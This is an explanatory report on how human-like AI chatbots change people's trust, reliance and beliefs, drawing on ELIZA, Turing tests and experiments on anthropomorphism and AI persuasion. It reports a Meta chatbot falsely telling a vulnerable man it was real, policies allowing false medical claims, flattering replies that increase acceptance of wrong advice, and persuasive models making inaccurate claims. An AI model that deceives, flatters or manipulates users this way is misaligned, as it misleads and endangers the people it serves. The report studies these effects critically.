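# How human-like AI agents change human behaviour, and whether AI risk discussion has neglected the effects

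## What human-like AI agents are, and which effects are in question

A human-like AI agent is an AI system that converses with people much as a person would, whether or not they know it is a machine. Examples include general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, companion apps for friendship or romance, and the AI characters that social media companies put into their messaging services. Talking with these agents may change what people believe, whom they trust, what they do and how they treat one another.

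In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase and set off for New York to meet Big sis Billie, a chatbot that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger and presented as a woman. Hurrying to the train in the dark, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the exchange of about a thousand words from transcripts that the family gave to Reuters. A notice at the top stated that AI had generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the character's name, near a blue check mark like those Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. Wongbandue, who had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, repeatedly asked whether Billie was real.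 He received replies that she was, along with a street address and a door code.

Two claims about such agents are in dispute: that they change people in ways nobody planned, and that people who assess the risks of AI have paid too little attention to these changes. For example, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) complain in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* that tests of language models measure intelligence and recall but never human-likeness. Wongbandue's death doesn't settle either claim, because he was ill and one death doesn't show how often anything similar happens.

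Persuasion is a change in someone's attitude or belief caused by a communication, as when Wongbandue came to believe that a woman was waiting for him. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's own judgement by concealing, deceiving or exploiting a weakness. The false assurance that Billie was real fits that description whether or not anyone at Meta intended it. Trust is a person's belief that the agent is competent and well-intentioned enough to depend on. Reliance is acting on the agent's advice or output, with or without trusting it. A student close to a deadline may hand in a chatbot's answer despite doubting it, so a questionnaire about trust can miss a good deal of reliance.

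### Why people treat machines as people

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings, intentions or a personality, to something that is not human. A human-like cue is a feature of a system's design or conversation that encourages this, such as a name, a voice, humour, warmth or claimed feelings. Billie, for example, had a name and a portrait, and declared a love that was more than sisterly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) stresses the distinction between the designer's cues and the observer's interpretation. The distinction matters because even very slight cues can lead people to anthropomorphise. In a classic experiment that the paper describes, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles saw pursuit, conflict and fear.

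Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also built a program with only thin human-like cues. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how it searched each typed sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence into pieces around it and fitted some of the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could discard the opening, swap the pronouns and print "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or went back to something earlier. The main script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who turns a patient's statements back as questions. Weizenbaum chose that setting because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. When a patient mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking, so the impression of understanding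 comes from the patient.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he recalled that she knew she was talking to a machine, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. At the time, he told the story as proof of how well the program kept up its illusion. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, students and colleagues also confessed personal problems to ELIZA, and they still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained that it understood nothing. Weizenbaum grew more alarmed over the years. He had already written in his 1966 paper that "a certain danger lurks there", as quoted in *How ELIZA’s Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility*, and in a 1976 book he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal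 people. All of this evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from one man watching people he knew, without counts or a comparison group.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University ran controlled experiments on how people treat computers. In one, people worked with a tutoring computer and then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on a different one. Those who used the same computer gave kinder ratings, much as people soften their verdict on someone who asks for it face to face. None of them thought the computer had feelings. The researchers described such results with the phrase "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to machines that they know are machines. Later studies found similar behaviour. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of the field by Festerling and Siraj (2021), cites work in which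 people who insulted a voice assistant, and then heard an empathetic reply, could feel guilty.

The finding doesn't explain why some people do this more than others. In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors. The first is that people know far more about being human than about being a computer, so they tend to think of a machine in human terms first, especially when it looks or acts like a person. The second is the wish to predict, since guessing at a machine's intentions is a quick way to make sense of erratic behaviour. The third is the wish for company, which leads people who lack human contact to look for it elsewhere. Two of these factors depend on the user's situation rather than the machine's design, so the theory implies that the same chatbot will affect people very differently. Festerling and Siraj broadly support this in their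 review, where they report that responses to human-like technology vary with people's needs for sociality and control, and with their age, culture and experience of technology.

### What language models changed

ELIZA's illusion broke easily because each reply drew on the user's last sentence and almost nothing before it. Weizenbaum noted how fast the replies deteriorated once a user stepped out of the patient's role. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, can keep up a varied conversation on nearly any subject. Until recently only people could do that, so fluent conversation was a fair sign of a mind. It no longer is. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for people's tendency to perceive an understanding subject in coherent, responsive text, much as they see faces in clouds. Knowing that a computer produced the text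 may not be enough to stop them.

The Turing test gives a rough measure of how human-like AI agents have become. In the three-party version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a program simultaneously, then decides which is the person. Judges who cannot tell them apart pick the program about half the time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test with several programs. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% and ELIZA in 23%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Judges still could not reliably identify the person in longer games. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they picked GPT-5 59% of the time in a fifteen-minute replication.

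Those high scores depended on a prompt that told the model to play an introverted young person fluent in internet slang. Without it, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36%. Bergen concluded that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A newer test weakens that conclusion. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and had it write its own role instructions, adding only a length limit. The game was in Finnish, a language with comparatively little training data and a wide gap between its formal and colloquial forms. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Many judges were misled because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that a player was human.

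The Finnish result is weaker than the American one because Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, a standard that is easier to meet with fewer judges. On their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect identification, the judges' final score was 0.03, but with only 36 people, the data are consistent with true values from about −0.30 to 0.36. The judges may have had some skill that the sample was too small to detect. GPT-4.5's 73% does not have this problem, since judges chose it over the actual human significantly more than half the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger project, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges across six tasks, including conversation, and finds that the gap between AI and humans is narrowing.

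Use has grown along with fluency. OpenAI announced more than a billion active users in July 2026, as AFP reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early November the company put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, of whom 250 million used its voice mode for dictation or conversation, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). These counts can include the same person more than once because people have several accounts and devices, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* stresses. Even allowing generously for duplicates, an effect on one user in a thousand would reach roughly a million people.

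### Mistaken identity, social response and belief in a mind

A Turing test measures whether people mistake a program for a human. Most ChatGPT users don't make that mistake, but some of the effects in question can occur without it. A person can know that an agent is an AI and still respond to it socially, as Weizenbaum's secretary did when she wanted privacy while using his chatbot. A person can also believe that an agent has a mind while knowing it is software. Freire and colleagues separate agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure, and a user may think a chatbot has plenty of one and none of the other.

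Treating these situations as the same leads to bad conclusions about remedies. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI corrects the belief that it is a person. But Weizenbaum's secretary already knew she was using a program, and a user who thinks that a chatbot suffers also knows it is an AI. Wongbandue's case is hard to classify. Billie was labelled as an AI, but when he asked whether she was real, the program falsely said yes. It is unclear from the transcript whether he ever took in the label.

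### Planned and unplanned effects

Some effects on users are the purpose of the product. Meta wanted people to use its products more often and for longer, and current and former employees told Horwitz that its chatbot policies reflected this. Two of them recalled Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complaining that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

Other effects are ones that the makers foresee and accept. Meta's internal standards permitted chatbots to give false information, such as that healing crystals treat advanced colon cancer, and chats opened with a warning about inaccuracy. Some effects surprise the makers. The invitation to a made-up New York address seems to be one of these, because the standards, which were more than 200 pages long, did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. However, somebody may have seen the possibility and allowed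 it.

Once an unforeseen effect has occurred, an AI's maker can expect it to happen again. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan, and by then Meta could hardly have been surprised by such invitations. One group may also foresee effects that another misses. Five months before the death, *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, said that the effects of human-like AI were often benign but warned that emotional connections to it could undermine users' privacy and autonomy. "Unplanned" therefore covers both the side effects that makers accepted and those that they missed.

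### How an experiment isolates a cause

Wongbandue's daughter told Horwitz that her father would probably have been deterred if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Nobody can replay his case without that claim to check whether she is right, but a randomised experiment can test whether such claims change people's behaviour in general. Researchers randomly assign many people to talk with either an agent that claims to be human or an otherwise identical agent that does not. Random assignment spreads lonely, ill and trusting people about evenly across both groups. If the groups then behave more differently than chance would explain, the claim to be human caused the difference. The American Turing test used this method to compare prompts, and found that persona instructions raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, a gain of 37 percentage points (pp).

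An experiment can only measure the effect of what differs between its groups. Suppose one group chats with a warm, witty agent about vaccines and the other group does nothing. A shift in opinion could come from the agent's warmth and wit, from the back-and-forth of conversation or from the facts about vaccines. To find out what human-likeness adds, researchers must give both groups the same facts in the same kind of conversation, and include the human-like cues for only one group. Many studies of persuasive AI lack such a comparison.

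Researchers can also mislead themselves by measuring many outcomes and reporting only the one that came out well. To guard against this, they can preregister a study, which means publishing their prediction and method of analysis before they see the data. Segersven and Henttonen preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would do better than chance. The judges did not, and because the prediction was public, the researchers could not claim afterwards that they had expected this result.

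Studies measure their outcomes on different scales, so comparing them takes a common unit. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.5, with bell-shaped scores, the average member of the higher group outscores about 69% of the lower group. If each judgement in the Finnish test is scored 1 when correct, −1 when wrong and 0 when undecided, judgements that rested on language averaged −0.35 and all the others about 0.13, a gap of 0.48. Dividing that gap by the spread of individual judgements, roughly 0.86, gives the d of 0.56 that Segersven and Henttonen report. A medium-sized d does not prove that relying on language made the judgements worse. The judges chose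 when to rely on it, and they may have done so mainly in rounds where the answers offered nothing better to go on.

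## From human-like cues to perceived humanness and trust

Many people who warn about human-like AI assume that cues such as a name or a warm tone make a chatbot seem more human, that seeming human makes people trust it more, and that this trust leads them to rely on what it tells them. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. For example, people may find a cheerful chatbot very human and still not believe what it says. People who rate a chatbot as human-like also often say that they trust it, but this correlation doesn't show that seeming human causes trust, because someone who simply enjoys chatbots would give high ratings on both questions.

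Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested the first two steps experimentally in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. In two studies, 3,500 people chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. All four researchers had ties to Google, which sells its own chatbots, though they state that the company had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

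### What people notice in a chatbot

The first study had 1,100 participants, 200 in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries: Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. They talked with the chatbot for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Everyone knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions. Even so, 68% of participants placed it on the human-like side of a five-point scale. Most also rated it as intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) and conscious (75%).

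The participants' own words make the last figure much less alarming. When asked what, if anything, had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human, about 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, 22.5% its speed and 18% its authenticity. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul, although three-quarters attributed consciousness to the chatbot when a survey item asked about it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that the survey items prompt people to agree. Someone who gives a chatbot four out of five for consciousness may mean only that it seemed alert. A rating after four minutes is also not a settled belief, since views on AI consciousness can change over a month's use.

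The percentages from the open answers are rough. A language model sorted the answers under 38 labels, and the two people who checked a sample of 100 often disagreed. Their average agreement was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The order of flow, understanding and speed is therefore uncertain, but unreliable labelling can't plausibly explain the gap between 32% and less than 0.5%.

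Ratings also varied widely between countries. The average was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, compared with 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of this gap may come from differences in how people in each country use rating scales. Men and women gave similar ratings, as did heavy and light users of AI. Ratings rose with age until around the late forties and then fell.

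### An experiment in six countries

For the second study, the researchers built four versions of the chatbot and randomly assigned 2,400 people to them, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The versions covered every combination of low and high settings for two features (a 2×2 design).

One feature was the chatbot's presentation, which the paper calls "design characteristics". On the high setting, the chatbot had a human emoji and the name Alex or a local equivalent, wrote informally with emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies as a person might. On the low setting, it had a robot emoji and answered quickly, evenly and neutrally. The other feature was "conversational sociability". On the high setting, the chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked social follow-up questions and adapted its personality to the user's style. On the low setting, it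 kept to facts and the task. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Human-like presentation alone raised the chatbot's average humanness rating by 0.204 points, and sociability alone raised it by 0.181, compared with the version that was low on both. Together they raised it by 0.386, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so neither kind of cue seems to depend on the other. The combined effect was fairly small (d of about 0.32), about half the gap between the two groups of countries in the first study. Within single countries, it was statistically clear only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. The cues did not significantly change how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was.

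Designers can therefore make a chatbot seem more human. To find out whether people also trusted it more, the researchers used a trust game, which the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. The participant starts with 100 points, worth real money, and may send any number of them, x, to the AI. The experimenters triple whatever arrives, and the AI then decides how many points, y, to send back:

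participant's final points = (100 − x) + y

A participant who sends 50 points turns them into 150. If the AI returns half, the participant ends up with 125 points, and if it returns nothing, with 50. Sending points benefits the participant only if the other player shares, so the amount sent measures trust through a choice that puts points at risk instead of through a questionnaire.

The most human-like chatbot received practically the same amount as the least human-like one (d = 0.002). A study too small to detect an effect could produce the same result, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran an equivalence test. It rejected the hypothesis that the cues changed trust by at least d = 0.20 in either direction. In a Bayesian analysis of the comparisons between versions, the data were 12 to 35 times more probable if the cues had no effect than if they had one. Self-reported trust did not rise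 significantly across the whole sample either.

This is good evidence against a strong effect, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. Suppose that each standard deviation of perceived humanness adds 0.3 standard deviations of trust. The cues raised perceived humanness by only 0.32 standard deviations, so they would raise trust by about 0.1, and the data can't exclude an effect that small with roughly 600 people in each group.

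The game's instructions also gave participants who took them literally good reason to send nothing, however friendly Alex had been. They said that nobody knew how the AI made its decisions, but that it was motivated to maximise its own points. In a game with only one round, a player with that motive keeps everything. In addition, the game measures whether people expect generosity, and someone may expect a chatbot to keep the points but still believe what it says about medicine.

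The cues did change how people behaved in the chat. Participants wrote more to the most human-like version than to the least human-like one (d = 0.25), though the paper's text describes this measure as the number of messages and a figure caption describes it as their length. Perceived humanness may explain little of this effect. The sociable chatbot asked follow-up questions, which people tend to answer, and it also wrote more itself, which may have encouraged longer exchanges. Still, a company that compared the two versions by counting messages would prefer the human-like one. It could also cite users' stated wishes, because 76% of participants in the first study said they wanted AI to be more human-like than the chatbot they had just used.

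### Brazil and Japan

Users in Brazil and Japan seem to have reacted in opposite ways, which the averages hide. In Brazil, human-like design made people more engaged, more willing to use the AI again and more inclined to see it as a friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, the version with human-like presentation but low sociability made people less willing to return, less inclined to see it as a friend and less trusting. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with human-like machines, may notice inauthenticity more readily. Users may also have found casual language and emojis from a stranger rude without any warmth.

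These national patterns are much less certain than the overall result. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of d = 0.40 or more within a country. The country results also consist of 108 estimates, covering six outcomes in six countries for three versions, each compared with the plainest one. If the cues had no effect anywhere, about five of those estimates would still have passed the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. The researchers call the country analyses exploratory and warn against drawing definitive conclusions about particular countries. They had also written a preregistration, but because of an upload problem it was not formally registered before they collected the data. Their case for governing AI differently in different cultures needs stronger evidence.

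The researchers also acknowledge limits on the main result. The conversations were about mundane topics, and people who want medical advice or comfort in a crisis might react differently. The interface used only text, every version ran on the same model, and the researchers measured reactions immediately after a chat of four or five minutes.

### Studies in which trust rose

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, got a different result with false health advice. The 477 adults in their study were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. It then misinformed them, for example by claiming that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

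Participants chatted with either a highly conversational assistant or a plainer one. According to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, the conversational version, called Aida, greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing. The plainer version did none of this. Both followed a prepared script, so the researchers could change the style while controlling the information.

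People trusted the conversational version more, even though it was misinforming them. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", their term for the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. Conversation made people less likely to apply it. Век reports that conversation did not lead people to think Aida was more accurate or objective, so their trust apparently grew because they had fewer reservations about machines.

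That result fits the causal chain quite well, since people trusted a chatbot more when it seemed less like a machine. The researchers preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned the chatbot's style, but they could not randomly assign how human it seemed. One of the cues is also ambiguous, because a chatbot that remembers what a user typed a minute ago seems more human but also seems to work better.

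*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports that adding speech to text led people to rate a language model as more human-like and its information as more accurate. Having the system call itself "I" instead of "the system" seems to be a weaker cue than voice, since it led people to rate the information as more accurate and less risky in only one of the contexts tested.

Warmth can raise both trust and perceived humanness without one causing the other. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people took part in more than 2,000 interactions with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy, which means understanding what another person thinks and feels, predicted both anthropomorphism and trust. Competence predicted trust but not anthropomorphism, so people can trust a chatbot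 more without seeing it as more human. They may trust a warm chatbot because apparent kindness is a reason to expect good intentions, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

A larger experiment on financial advice has the same difficulty. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) studied 1,256 people and distinguished cognitive trust, which rests on an adviser's ability and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on feeling cared for. People who perceived the system as more human-like reported more of both, and this trust went with a lower sense of risk. Among people who knew little about finance, perceived humanness was linked through cognitive trust to seeing less risk, but among those who knew a lot it was linked to seeing more. The researchers based their model on perceived humanness because two people can find the same interface human-like to different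 degrees. But people inclined to see humanity in software may also be inclined to trust it, and the model can't fully separate the two.

A review of research on trust in AI found no consistent effect of human-like design. For *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) screened 1,565 articles and kept 33 in which researchers tested how a design feature affects trust. Only five of these concerned anthropomorphism. In one, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. In another, researchers found no difference between human-like and other explanations. In a third, describing an adviser as human affected whether people took its advice, but only when the researchers controlled for its perceived competence. In the fourth, long-term users of voice assistants who saw them as more human-like credited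 them with more integrity. In the fifth, warmth increased trust more than competence did when the chatbot looked human-like, and the reverse was true when it looked machine-like.

Part of the confusion is about what trust means. Of the 33 studies, 12 did not define it, and the other 21 took their definitions from nine different sources. Nearly three-quarters measured trust only by asking people about it. Abramson and colleagues searched for work published up to June 2025, so their review omits the later experiments on health advice and finance.

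### From trust to reliance

The last step of the chain, reliance, matters most in practice because a false belief about a chatbot does little damage until someone acts on it. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, measured reliance directly. They asked 462 working adults which country had the larger population in each of six pairs. After each answer, an AI recommended the other country, and the participant could switch or stay. The advice was therefore right only when the participant's first answer was wrong.

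For half the participants, the AI noted their choice and gave its recommendation. For the other half, it first acknowledged their perspective and called their answer understandable, then gave the same recommendation. The second group rated the AI as more socially intelligent (d = 0.64) and switched to its answer more often, both when it was wrong (32.3% of cases, against 24.2%) and when it was right (39.4%, against 26.3%).

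These are substantial changes in behaviour from a few sentences that contained no extra evidence about population. The friendlier message was also longer, more personal and mildly flattering, so it is unclear which aspect of it produced the changes. It is also unclear whether trust was responsible. Mizrak and colleagues asked about the AI's authority and reliability only after the task, and they found no statistically significant indirect effect of the friendly message on harmful switching through perceived social intelligence. Tactful disagreement may instead make people doubt themselves.

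In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants each answered six hard factual questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, it either correctly named a tigress from Champawat or wrongly named the Anopheles mosquito. Participants were free to look things up, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with the neutral one, possibly because the warm chatbot left them less certain of their own answers. The sample was small, and participants were paid only 10 pence per question answered, which gave them little reason to make an effort.

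### Why the results differ

The low stakes of a chat about food may partly explain the null result in the trust game, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think that medical or financial advice could produce a different outcome. But stakes can't fully explain it. In the population quiz, a friendlier message changed participants' answers even though the task was harmless and unpaid. The stakes were also low in the health experiment, where participants believed they were testing a product and didn't have to make real treatment decisions.

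A more important difference is that the chatbots in those experiments told people something they could accept or reject, whereas GPT-4o chatted pleasantly with people about dinner before they decided whether to trust it with their points. That decision depends on whether people think the agent intends to share its winnings, while believing a chatbot about cancer depends largely on whether they think it knows the subject. Human-like cues may affect trust in an agent's intentions but not in its knowledge, or the reverse.

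The researchers' explanation is that the cues left perceived competence unchanged, and that seeming human builds trust only when people also think an agent is capable and shares their goals. An experiment with 410 people, which Mizrak and colleagues describe, supports this. People who attributed intelligence to a language model were much more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed feelings to it were not. The health experiment doesn't fit this explanation, however, because conversational style raised trust there without making Aida seem more accurate. Perceived competence clearly helps build trust, but an increase in it is apparently not always necessary.

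The kind of cue also differed. A name or an emoji doesn't show whether advice is sound, but a reply that engages with the user's own reasoning may seem to. Spoken cues may be stronger than written ones, although Abramson and colleagues cite two small healthcare studies in which people trusted text more because it was easier to process. Having a body may also matter. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of robot experiments in which anthropomorphism reliably increased trust.

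Finally, even the plainest of the four chatbots was still GPT-4o, which two-thirds of people in the first study had found human-like without any name, emoji or instruction to be warm. All four groups had fluent conversations, so even if fluency accounts for most of the perceived humanness and trust, the experiment could measure only what the extra cues added. It can't show how much more people trust a chatbot than they would trust the same information on a plain web page.

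Differences in what researchers measured and in whether the chatbot gave advice probably explain more of the disagreement than differences in the stakes do. An experiment could test this by having the same people play the trust game with a chatbot and then decide whether to follow its advice.

### Calibrated trust

Trust in an agent is calibrated when it roughly matches the agent's actual reliability on the task, so more trust can be better. According to *But it sounded confident*, users of medical chatbots should be confident enough to consider a suggestion and critical enough to question it or consult a professional. This is difficult, according to *Why we believe chatbots*, because people tend to base their trust on fluency, confidence and responsiveness, which reveal little about accuracy. As a result, some people trust chatbots too much, and others refuse to trust them at all.

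Suppose that a user answers 100 questions, each with two options, in a field where the user is right 70% of the time and the agent 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the answers divide up like this:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User right | 42 | 28 |
| User wrong | 18 | 12 |

A user who always follows the agent corrects 18 mistakes but gives up 28 correct answers, so the total falls from 70 to 60 per 100. If the agent were right 90% of the time, a user who always ignored it would get 20 fewer answers right per 100 than one who always followed it. A warmer tone doesn't change the numbers in the table, but it may change how often the user follows the agent. Training a model to be warmer can also lower its accuracy, and users may then trust a less accurate model more.

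The table also shows why a single level of trust is crude. If the user could tell which of the 46 disagreements the agent had got right, the total would rise to 88, well above what either would reach alone. To do this, the user would need to know when the agent is reliable as well as how often.

In the population quiz, participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time. Their final answers were right about 58% of the time with the neutral AI and 57.5% with the friendly one, calculated from the switching rates in each group and assuming that both groups started out equally accurate. Both groups would have done better to ignore the advice. The friendly message made participants more compliant but barely changed their accuracy, because it led them to accept about five more wrong recommendations per 100 decisions and nearly five more right ones. With an adviser that was wrong more often,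 the same compliance would have lowered their accuracy more.

This quiz can't show whether friendliness makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, because the participants' own first answers determined whether the advice was right. Yazan and colleagues randomised the chatbot's accuracy and found that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers. That is a more direct sign of poor calibration, though it comes from a much smaller group.

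Checking answers would help, but many people don't do it. In the health experiment, Liao and Sundar gave some participants an optional button for verifying Aida's claims, and only 61 of 122 pressed it, according to Век. Some of the other participants had to press a button before they could continue, and others saw only a small warning icon. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, as McVerry reports.

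Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person, including how much they had trusted chatbots beforehand, rather than on the answer itself. Some participants checked everything because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never saw a need to check. People who consulted another AI tended to answer more accurately, but those who used ordinary web search did not.

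## How conversation with an AI changes beliefs, and whether seeming human adds to it

A chatbot that argues with a user can respond to each objection and raise new points for as long as the user keeps typing, whereas one that answers a quiz question makes a single recommendation. Since 2024, experiments have shown that a few minutes of such argument can change political opinions, and even conspiracy beliefs that many psychologists had considered almost immune to evidence. It is much less clear why these conversations work, and whether they work better when the AI seems human.

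### How far opinions move

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand introduced the basic method in a 2024 paper in *Science*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained their reasons and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, responding to the reasons each participant had given. A comparison group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. Arguing about the theory lowered confidence in it by about 20% on average, and the drop had not faded two months later. But many of these beliefs may not have mattered much to the people who held them. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that the most common topic, at about 15%, was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, while only about 8% of the theories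 concerned health.

In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received personal details such as the participant's age, gender and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, people's odds of moving toward their opponent's view were 81% higher than after a debate with a person without them. If the chance of moving were otherwise 50%, this would raise it to about 64%. Without the details, GPT-4 and the human debaters did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. The humans were ordinary participants rather than trained campaigners, and the researchers measured opinions only straight after the debate.

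Hause Lin, Rand, Pennycook and colleagues tested the method in election campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to chat with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). In Canada and Poland, the same approach moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect persisted a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). In another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts also reached double digits, perhaps because voters had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump.

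Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, several of whom work at the British government's AI Security Institute, ran by far the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Its three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Averaged over all the versions tested, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than the control group did, and those who had disagreed at the start ended up 15.2 points closer. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

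An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale can happen without anyone changing sides, because everyone could move from 30 to 40 and remain opposed. The effect on likely Trump voters was about four times that of campaign advertisements researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020, but an advertisement takes perhaps thirty seconds and doesn't ask for a reply. Lin's participants had also agreed to take part in a study and knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, and few voters would start such a conversation unprompted.

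### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes a model persuasive by randomly giving it one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as it could. Others prescribed a technique, such as storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) or deep canvassing, in which campaigners exchange personal experiences with voters and avoid judging them. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing relies on rapport more than almost any other campaign method, so this result is some evidence that imitating human rapport isn't what makes AI persuasive.

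Models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. However, the researchers did not set the number of claims directly, and an instruction that produces more claims may also produce longer or more confident replies. In a more direct test, Lin and colleagues stopped the model from using facts, and its persuasive effect fell by more than half, according to Petrova (2025) in *AI can change political opinions*.

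Persuasion by facts has a cost in accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The share was lower in the conditions that persuaded best. With the instruction to use facts, for example, only 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training:

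| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift among all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among those who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
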